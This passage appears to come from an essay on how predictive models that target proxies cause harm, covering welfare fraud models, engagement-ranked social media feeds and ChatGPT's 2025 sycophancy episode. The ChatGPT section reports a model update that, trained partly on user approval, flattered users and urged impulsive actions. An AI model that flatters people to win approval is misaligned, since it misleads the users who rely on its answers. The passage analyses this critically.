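The benefits are modest too. The department's most senior official told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Trendall puts this at 2,300 refusals a year, less than 0.2% of the number of advances DWP pays. Other measures accounted for most of the reduction in this kind of fraud, and DWP did not say whether the savings had covered the model's cost.

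DWP prefers to say that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random checks. This can be true even if most referrals are mistaken. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advances in a year, or 7.5%. If about 7.5% of requests involved fraud or error and the model found them at three times that rate, fewer than a quarter of its referrals would be correct. This calculation is rough because it treats a share of the money as a share of the requests and leaves out fraud that other checks have already stopped.

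In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that confidential information from DWP satisfied the IMA that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This is an important difference from the Dutch system, but it concerns the model's inputs. In DWP's own analysis, non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely to be referred. Similarly, Optum's cost model did not use race but gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

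DWP sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee a letter on the model's effectiveness in July 2026, and it is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again says that staff will make every decision. These reviews are meant to find claims that are incorrect for any reason, so a model that predicts errors would suit them better than it suits a search for fraud. But staff, or later users of the data, may start to treat the people it selects as suspects.

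### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for checking welfare applications. Its model, Smart Check, scored each application and flagged those above 0.56 for further investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the designers knew apparently neutral inputs could act as proxies for demographic groups.

The model's target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and its labels came from the city's past investigations. This term is more accurate than "fraud", because the city wanted help deciding whom to investigate. But the labels depend on caseworkers' earlier judgement. Lighthouse Reports points out that caseworkers may have wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants "investigation-worthy" more often than Dutch applicants. A model trained on such labels can reproduce the caseworkers' bias.

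The training data also differed from the applications that the model would score. Caseworkers had already picked out the suspicious cases, so more than half of the training examples carried the label. The share would be much lower among ordinary applications, so the model's scores would be too high for them. Suppose that half of the training examples were investigation-worthy but only one in ten new applications is. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of about 1.27 to 1 in the training data. The baseline odds are nine times lower for new applications, so the adjusted odds are about 0.14 to 1, or a probability of 12%. Without this adjustment, an official might think the applicant was more likely than not to need investigating.

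The city tried to correct the model for bias and ran a pilot, but then dropped the system. This kind of correction can change how a model distributes its errors among groups, but it cannot identify which of the old labels were wrong. To find those, the city would have needed to re-examine a sample of applications more carefully.

### How selective checking confirms a model

In the nursing-home case, past decisions changed how long patients stayed. In welfare, past decisions also determine which outcomes an agency records, because it learns whether a claim was wrong only if somebody checks it.

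Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 claims, 100 of which contain an error. Because of an old prejudice against North, staff check 300 claims there and 100 in South, choosing at random within each district. An analyst then trains a model on all 2,000 claims, treating unchecked claims as correct. The next year, with the same number of new claims and errors, staff use their 400 checks on the claims with the highest scores.

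| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, each year | 100 | 100 |
| Claims checked in year 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found in year 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Error rate in the training data | 3% | 1% |
| Claims checked in year 2 | 400 | 0 |
| Errors found in year 2 | 40 | 0 |

In the first year's records, North looks three times as bad as South. In the second year, staff find none of South's 100 errors. By the end of that year they have found 70 errors in North and 10 in South in total, so North looks seven times as bad. The districts are equally honest and equally careless, but each new batch of data supports the model more strongly.

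The analyst could avoid this mistake by training only on checked claims, since staff found an error in 10% of them in both districts. This works only if staff are equally strict in both. If they are more suspicious of North and count trivial faults there, they might report errors in 15% of the claims they check in North and 10% in South. The training data would then reflect their prejudice even without any unchecked claims. The Dutch system was vulnerable to this problem because the model learned from past cases, and officials could treat a missing signature as fraud.

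DWP's random sample is a good defence against the first mistake. If the city in the example checked 100 random claims in each district, it would expect to find ten errors in both. Such checks are unpopular with managers because most find nothing, and they burden people whom nobody has a reason to suspect. Hiding the scores from staff, as DWP does, helps with the second mistake by giving them less reason to search some files harder than others. But caseworkers who already think that foreign claimants are dishonest may still misjudge a randomly chosen file when they see a foreign name on it.

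## Clicks and approval as a stand-in for what users value

Social media users have access to far more posts than they can read, so companies use a model to choose which ones to show first. For each post, the model predicts the chance that the user will click on it, like it, reply to it or share it. Companies call these actions *engagement*. The stakes of a single prediction are very low. A bad one wastes a second of the user's time, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't list feed ranking as a high-risk use. Any harm comes from the number of predictions. Facebook had nearly three billion users in 2021, so if each saw 100 posts a day, its model chose nearly 300 billion posts a day.

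Companies say they aim to show posts that users value. Ziv Epstein, a researcher at MIT, told Stanford University (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is "easy to measure". Companies also sell their users' attention to advertisers, so engagement is partly a goal in itself, much as cost is for a hospital that wants to save money.

### From predictions to a feed

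In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes. A system of this kind multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Here p is the predicted chance of an action and w is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

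The weights can matter as much as the predictions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154. An insulting post about the user's political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The insulting post ranks above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

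All four predictions in this example could be perfectly calibrated. The user may reply to the insult only to say how unfair it is, but the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. The company also sees users' reactions only to the posts it shows them, just as a welfare agency finds errors only in the claims it checks.

### The audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

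Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The questions covered the emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, users also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side. Someone who follows angry accounts will find angry tweets in both lists, so a difference between the lists suggests an effect of the ranking, not just of whom the user follows.

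In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues give these figures for the political tweets:

| Share of political tweets | Ranked by engagement | In time order |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressing hostility to the author's political opponents | 46% | 38% |
| From the user's own political side | 50% | 48% |
| From the other side | 16% | 11% |

The ranking made political content angrier, but most of the political tweets in time order were angry too. The last two rows show that the algorithm gave users more tweets from the other side than they would otherwise have seen, and that users felt worse about their opponents after reading the tweets it chose than after reading the latest ones. This contradicts the common belief that feeds seal people off from opposing views.

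Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred time order by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement. Judged by usage, the algorithm was a success, and Twitter could not have learned from that measure that users disliked the algorithm's selection of political tweets.

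The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The algorithm also influenced the time-ordered list, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them. That influence probably makes the measured differences too small.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. The user's *stated preference* feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and it made users feel happier.

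However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When asked what they want to see, people apparently screen out only the attacks on their own side. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after the engagement feed.

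The researchers reduced this problem with a small change. The original version broke ties between tweets at random, and many tweets were tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had much less hostility and did not show users more tweets from their own side. The change did not lower the feed's score on stated preference, because users had rated the tied tweets equally. A real platform could choose from thousands of posts instead of twenty, which might make such a compromise easier, but the study could not test that.

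### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement seem to be much better proxies than others. In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users to rate how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal freedom. The researchers used a language model to identify which of these values each post in the users' feeds expressed, then calculated how closely each user's ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

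Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The users' own actions suggest a reason. The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their stated values about as well as the accounts they followed did, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People seem to repost what they agree with and reply to what they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but each reply carries 27 times the weight of a like, so seven replies count for about twice as much as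 93 likes.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The data on personal engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. The researchers also did not test the explanation by changing the weights. They relied on the 2023 code, and X may have changed its weights since.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A company can try to fix a poor proxy by choosing a better one, as Facebook did in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

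No database records whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook needed a formula. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe it from internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained:

- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text, earned 5 points.
- A significant comment or reshare earned 30 points.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Before that adjustment, four long comments from people who hated a post were worth more than 100 likes. The angry face was one of the 5-point emojis. Facebook gave reactions a higher value because it took them to signal a stronger emotional response (Nieman Lab, 2021).

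Facebook set the first weights quickly. CNN Business quoted an internal note on the question of how to use rigorous research to decide the value of a like or a comment "in a little over one month". A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to the change and that the company tested several versions before launch.

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that falling engagement was a second, less public reason for the change. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. These surveys are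 some of the best evidence in the documents because they come closer to measuring the intended goal than comment counts do.

Publishers and politicians adapted their posts to the formula, whereas patients scored by a hospital's cost model could hardly adapt to it. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, but the researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

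Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts that its model predicted long chains of users would reshare. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but said, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the proxy that the change was meant to repair, so Facebook was judging the repair by its effect on that same proxy.

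Facebook disputed the Journal's account. In a statement to Fox Business, it defended its aim of promoting posts that start conversations, and a spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that a company can study a proposed fix and reasonably reject it. That is a fair point about individual proposals, but it does not refute the user surveys. Facebook itself announced in August 2021 that it would expand tests of giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. An engineering vice president told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

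### Whether feeds change attitudes

Researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users to test whether angrier feeds change what people believe or are only unpleasant. Many of these experiments measure *affective polarization*, or hostility between supporters of opposing parties, by asking people to rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For a week, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. In the preprint, they report that people who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees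 colder. They say each change is comparable to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Users also reported more anger and sadness when they saw more hostile posts, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect readers, but it doesn't show that readers see them because of engagement ranking. Political posts in the study got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that hostility doesn't always increase engagement, though Milli's audit did find more of it among the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose.

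*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found smaller effects. It used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Some rankings moved constructive posts up or hostile posts down, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Because the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, a change by the platforms might have a larger effect.

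Engagement ranking kept people on Facebook 0.37 minutes longer per day than the alternative rankings did, and on Reddit 0.2 minutes longer, but people spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X with the alternatives. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users exposed people to less toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

Several earlier experiments found little or no effect on attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which changed what they saw and reduced their engagement but did not detectably change their politics. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, got a similar result by reducing posts from politically like-minded sources. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble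 recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), YouTube-style recommendations changed which videos people chose but barely changed their opinions. People in its main experiments watched only five videos, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these null results. In 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on people's political views. But among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, turning it on made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable,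 compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed.

The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after it was turned off. Turning it off therefore doesn't restore the feed a person would have had without it. The researchers found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty in either direction. They tested X's algorithm as a whole, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift came from predicting engagement and how much from the company's other choices.

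The experiments change what some users see while everyone else goes on posting as before, so they miss any effect a ranking has by changing what publishers and politicians produce. The Facebook documents suggest that this limitation is important. On present evidence, changes to a feed can have small effects on how people feel about their opponents and on some of their political views. The evidence that engagement ranking is a main cause of political division is much weaker.

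### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

Chatbot companies face a similar choice of target. They want helpful and accurate answers, but users' approval is easier to record. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

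OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a request, *reward signals* score them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

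Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its signals, but it believes something similar happened when the changes in its update together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Those changes included the thumbs ratings, newer data and the use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment.

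The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. The trial used thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it partly tested the model against the same kind of approval that had helped to train it. A flattering model would probably do well on such a test. The evaluators of the hospital cost score made much the same mistake when they checked its predictions against cost.

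Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's guidelines for the model discouraged such behaviour. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good metrics. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

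OpenAI monitored use of the new version for two days and concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently. It also admitted it had not focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Answers that merely please the user do little damage when the task is a birthday poem, but they could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI acknowledged this risk but did not estimate how many users the flattering answers affected, or how badly. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company's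 tests can miss a problem with a proxy than of the harm the proxy caused.

OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should be a better target, because people who enjoy being flattered about a business plan may be disappointed when the plan fails. It is still a proxy, though, because a user who never finds out that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

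### Do clicks reveal what people want?

Many economists would object that what people do is better evidence of their wishes than what they say. They call the wishes implied by behaviour *revealed preferences*. Survey answers don't commit people to anything, and people may give the ones that make them look good. Someone who claims to want thoughtful political analysis but always opens the celebrity gossip may prefer gossip. On this view, a feed ranked by survey answers instead of clicks would be patronising, and people would probably use it less.

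The objection is partly right for ordinary content. Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and most advocates of stated preferences want companies to use them alongside engagement data, not in place of it. Engagement data are also plentiful, whereas few users answer surveys or press a "show less" button.

But different behaviours can suggest different preferences. In Epstein's study, following an account and reposting matched people's stated values much better than replying did. A company that gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like is therefore deciding which behaviour counts, rather than simply deferring to its users, and people may reply to a post because they want to argue with it, not because they want to see more like it. Approval of a chatbot's answer is similarly ambiguous, since a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right or only that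 it was pleasant to read.

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use these predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. A better target may therefore cost platforms little money, although they still rely mainly on engagement.

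Even a perfect measure of what each user wants would leave out the effects on other people. In the audit, ranking posts by users' stated preferences did not reduce attacks on their opponents, and some of the rankings that reduced polarization in Stray's experiment made the feed slightly less pleasant to use. A company that wants its users to be less hostile to one another would have to make that a separate goal, and some users would object to the company choosing it for them.

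## Why accurate predictions still did harm

The table compares the five cases, using the Dutch childcare benefit for welfare and Twitter for social media.

| | Medical cost | Missed appointments | Length of stay | Childcare benefit | Social media feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Find the patients who most need extra care | See patients without wasting staff time | Pay for care while the patient needs it | Find fraud | Show posts that users value |
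| Prediction target | Next year's total cost | Whether the patient misses the visit | Days until similar patients left | Incorrect applications | Likes, replies and other engagement |
| Action attached | Offer a place in a care programme | Double-book likely no-shows | Review coverage near the predicted date | Suspend payments and investigate | Put high-scoring posts first |
| Who bore the loss | Sick patients with low spending, many of them Black | Patients who came and had to wait | Patients who needed longer than average, and their families | Parents who had made small mistakes or none | Users who saw angrier politics than they wanted |
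| Check passed | Cost predictions fitted Black and White patients about equally well | The probabilities were reliable enough to build efficient schedules | No published test, but staff had to keep stays close to the forecast | No known accuracy test, but enforcement had to pay for itself | People spent more time on the platform |
| How the problem came to light | Researchers compared scores with medical records | Researchers computed schedules from a clinic's records | Reporters obtained internal documents | Parents came forward and parliament investigated | Researchers asked users about the posts |

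The checks measured either how accurately a system predicted its target or how much the organisation gained. Finding the harm required collecting other data, such as blood test results or users' opinions of what they had read.

Only the cost score has a well-documented record of predicting its target accurately for the groups it disadvantaged. Nobody independent has shown that nH Predict or the Dutch model was accurate. But better predictions would not have been enough to prevent harm, because each of the five problems below can occur even when a model predicts its target perfectly.

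### Unequal measurement

Let N be the number of chronic conditions a patient has, and let C be the patient's recorded cost. Suppose the health system spends a fixed amount per condition, r, which depends on the patient's group g:

C = r_g × N

Suppose the cost per condition, r, is $2,000 in group A and $1,600 in group B, whose members have more trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give a score of $8,000 to a group A patient with four conditions and a group B patient with five, so the hospital will treat them as equally needy. At every score, patients in group B have 1.25 times as many conditions as those in group A.

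An auditor who checks calibration on cost will find nothing wrong, because patients with a score of $8,000 go on to cost $8,000 on average in both groups. That would be true even if patients in group B had ten conditions each and the system spent only $800 per condition on them. The auditor needs data on illness to detect such a gap in spending per condition.

In this example, passing the calibration check even guarantees the disparity. If a score of s is calibrated on cost in each group, then E[C | s, g] = s. Replacing C with r_g × N and dividing by r_g gives

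E[N | s, g] = s / r_g

so average need at a given score must differ whenever r differs. This is label choice bias in its simplest form.

A model could use the number of conditions each patient has without using their group. If the groups are equally large at every level of illness, it will predict $1,800 per condition and give everyone with five conditions a score of $9,000. This ranks patients correctly by need. But patients with five conditions will cost $10,000 in group A and $8,000 in group B, so the auditor will report that the model is biased. Adjusting the scores to match each group's costs would create the disparity in need, because patients in group B would get lower scores than equally sick patients in group A.

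The numbers in the example are close to the real ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for its programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. If cost were exactly proportional to illness, that would mean about a fifth less spending per condition on Black patients.

Label errors mostly cancel out if they are random and equally common in both groups. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that the danger comes from errors that are not random. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch that differs between groups. The paper distinguishes predicting the wrong thing, such as cost, from measuring the right thing less accurately for some people. An example of the second is a clinical measurement that is less accurate for Black patients, which could delay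 changes to their ventilator settings. Changing the target would not help those patients, who need a better instrument.

Including each patient's race or ethnicity in the model's inputs does not solve the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes, using age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Black patients go to primary-care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics, so doctors have fewer chances to diagnose them. Even with race as an input, the model's scores did not match the groups' actual rates of diabetes when the researchers counted cases found by blood tests.

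*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares wrong labels with another common explanation for unfair models, too few people from a disadvantaged group in the training data. Using seven datasets, the researchers removed some or all of the group's members from the training data, or changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Leaving people out mattered less than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels could do much more damage, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. This fits the example above, in which the model could give group B lower scores only if it could tell the groups apart. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the experiment cannot show how common such errors are in practice.

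Amsterdam's welfare model may also have had unequal labels, if caseworkers judged non-Dutch applicants more strictly. Unequal measurement can affect kinds of content as well as groups of people. People also reply to posts they dislike, so two posts with the same predicted number of replies can have very different value to the user. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes recommender systems as predicting clicks to try to identify preferences, though people can click mindlessly.

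### Omitted losses

A model can measure its target equally well for everyone and still lead to bad decisions, because the target is only one of the things that matter. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem using bail records of 758,027 defendants in New York City, where the law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. In a simulation, jailing defendants in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people.

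That result could have been misleading if judges were also pursuing other goals. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may be avoiding a racial disparity, or may care more about violence than about missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *omitted payoff bias* for cases where a prediction looks like an improvement because the comparison leaves out some consequences. They tested for it and found that a suitable ranking could reduce racial disparities and every category of crime, including violent crime. They had chosen to study bail because it has few such omissions. A sentencing judge also considers deterrence, retribution and remorse, which were not in the study's data, so a better forecast of reoffending would not prove that a computer could choose better sentences.

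In the five cases, the omitted consequences were mostly losses to other people. Suppose a welfare agency is deciding whether to accuse a family of fraud. An investigation costs €250, the agency recovers €5,000 if the family is guilty, and an innocent family loses €20,000 through debt, eviction or lost work. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected gain is:

- 5,000p − 250, if the agency counts only its own money. This is positive when p is above 5%.
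- 5,000p − 250 − 20,000(1 − p), if it also counts the innocent family's loss. This is positive only when p is above 81%.

A perfectly calibrated score of 30% justifies an accusation under the first calculation but not under the second. The Dutch authorities had an even worse incentive than this agency because they also recovered money from parents who had only made mistakes.

An insurer that ends a nursing-home stay too early keeps the savings, while the patient's family may have to pay for the remaining weeks. A clinic's scheduling formula counts patients' total waiting time but not how it is distributed among them, so an efficient schedule can make the same people wait repeatedly. The race-aware scheduler partly corrected this omission.

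### Decision dependency

Past decisions can make people seem to need less help than they do. Suppose a clinic has always phoned some of its patients before their appointments. Its records cover 100 patients who have missed earlier visits and 100 who booked far in advance.

| | Missed visits before | Booked long in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Phoned | 60, of whom 6 did not come | 10, of whom 1 did not come |
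| Not phoned | 40, of whom 12 did not come | 90, of whom 18 did not come |
| Recorded no-show rate | 18% | 19% |
| No-show rate without a call | 30% | 20% |

A model trained on all these records will rate the second group as slightly riskier because the earlier calls reduced no-shows in the first. If the clinic can make only 100 calls, it will now phone the second group and stop phoning the first, even though a call reduces no-shows by 20 percentage points in the first group and by only 10 in the second.

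Let T be 1 if the clinic phoned a patient and 0 if it did not, and let Y be 1 if the patient missed the visit. The model has estimated E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the clinic's past decisions. To choose whom to phone by risk, the clinic needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without a call. Zhang and Coston give two formulas for it. The simpler one uses only the patients who got no call:

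E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The other uses everyone but gives each patient a weight w:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X]

The weight is 0 for patients who got a call. For the rest it is 1/p₀(X), where p₀(X) is the share of similar patients who got no call. In the first group p₀(X) is 0.4, so each patient who got no call counts 2.5 times. The 12 no-shows among them count as 30 out of 100, the same 30% that the simpler formula gives.

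Both formulas depend on four assumptions:

- *Consistency*: a patient who got no call had the outcome that they would have had without a call.
- *No interference*: phoning one patient does not affect whether another comes.
- *Conditional ignorability*: among patients with the same features, the clinic's choice of whom to phone had nothing to do with who would have missed the visit without a call.
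- *Overlap*: the clinic left some patients of every type unphoned.

Conditional ignorability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. If receptionists phoned the patients who had sounded unsure when they booked, the patients they didn't phone were more reliable, so the true risk without a call is above 30%. The clinic cannot detect this from its records because nobody wrote down how the patients sounded. Analysts who use language models may not hear about the assumptions. When Zhang and Coston told the newest models to train only on cases without the intervention, the models wrote suitable code every time but named a relevant assumption in only 95 of 450 answers.

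The simpler formula can fail badly in the nursing-home case. In the earlier example, three similar patients needed 14, 20 and 38 days, and the insurer stopped paying on day 20. The recorded average was 18 days, and the true average was 24. If an analyst tried to correct for the insurer's decision by leaving out the patient whose coverage it ended, the average would fall to 17 days, even further from the truth. The insurer ended that patient's coverage because the stay was long, so leaving out the stays it cut short removes the patients who needed the most care.

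*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a paper on using AI to judge whether treatment is pointless, suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. The same objection applies to this proposal. It could work well if the decisions were unrelated to how patients would have fared without them, but it could make matters worse if doctors had withdrawn treatment from the patients who were recovering most slowly.

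Some decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. A welfare agency does not learn whether an unchecked claim was correct, and a court does not learn whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem using New York cases, which reach strict and lenient judges more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, since their outcomes were known, and simulated jailing more of them in order of predicted risk. The next most lenient fifth of judges had jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the first and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing by predicted risk achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 2.8 points. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests also reveals outcomes that would otherwise be unknown.

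Correcting for past decisions leaves any other problem with the target in place. In Zhang and Coston's healthcare task, the target was a patient's expected cost without a care-management programme. This is better than recorded cost because it does not penalise patients whom the programme has already helped. But it still gives too little priority to patients who cost less because they have trouble getting care.

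### Pressure on the proxy

A proxy that works reasonably well on average can work much less well at the top of a ranking. Suppose a post's engagement score is the sum of two unrelated parts, its value to the reader and how provocative it is, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If a post scores 10 points above average, typically 5 of those points come from value and 5 from provocation. If it scores 30 points above average, typically 15 come from each, so the score overstates the post's value by 15 points instead of 5. If provocation has twice the spread of value, typically only 6 of the 30 points come from value.

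In this example, choosing the top posts still beats choosing at random, as long as provocation itself does no harm. If it does, showing only the most extreme posts may leave readers worse off. A feed is especially vulnerable because it selects a few posts from thousands. The hospital's cost score had a milder form of the problem. In the label experiment, the patients with the highest predicted cost accounted for a much larger share of spending than of chronic conditions.

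The link between proxy and goal can weaken further when people respond to the proxy, an effect often called Goodhart's law. This happened when publishers adapted their posts to Facebook's formula. naviHealth's target also gave its coordinators a reason to keep stays close to the forecast.

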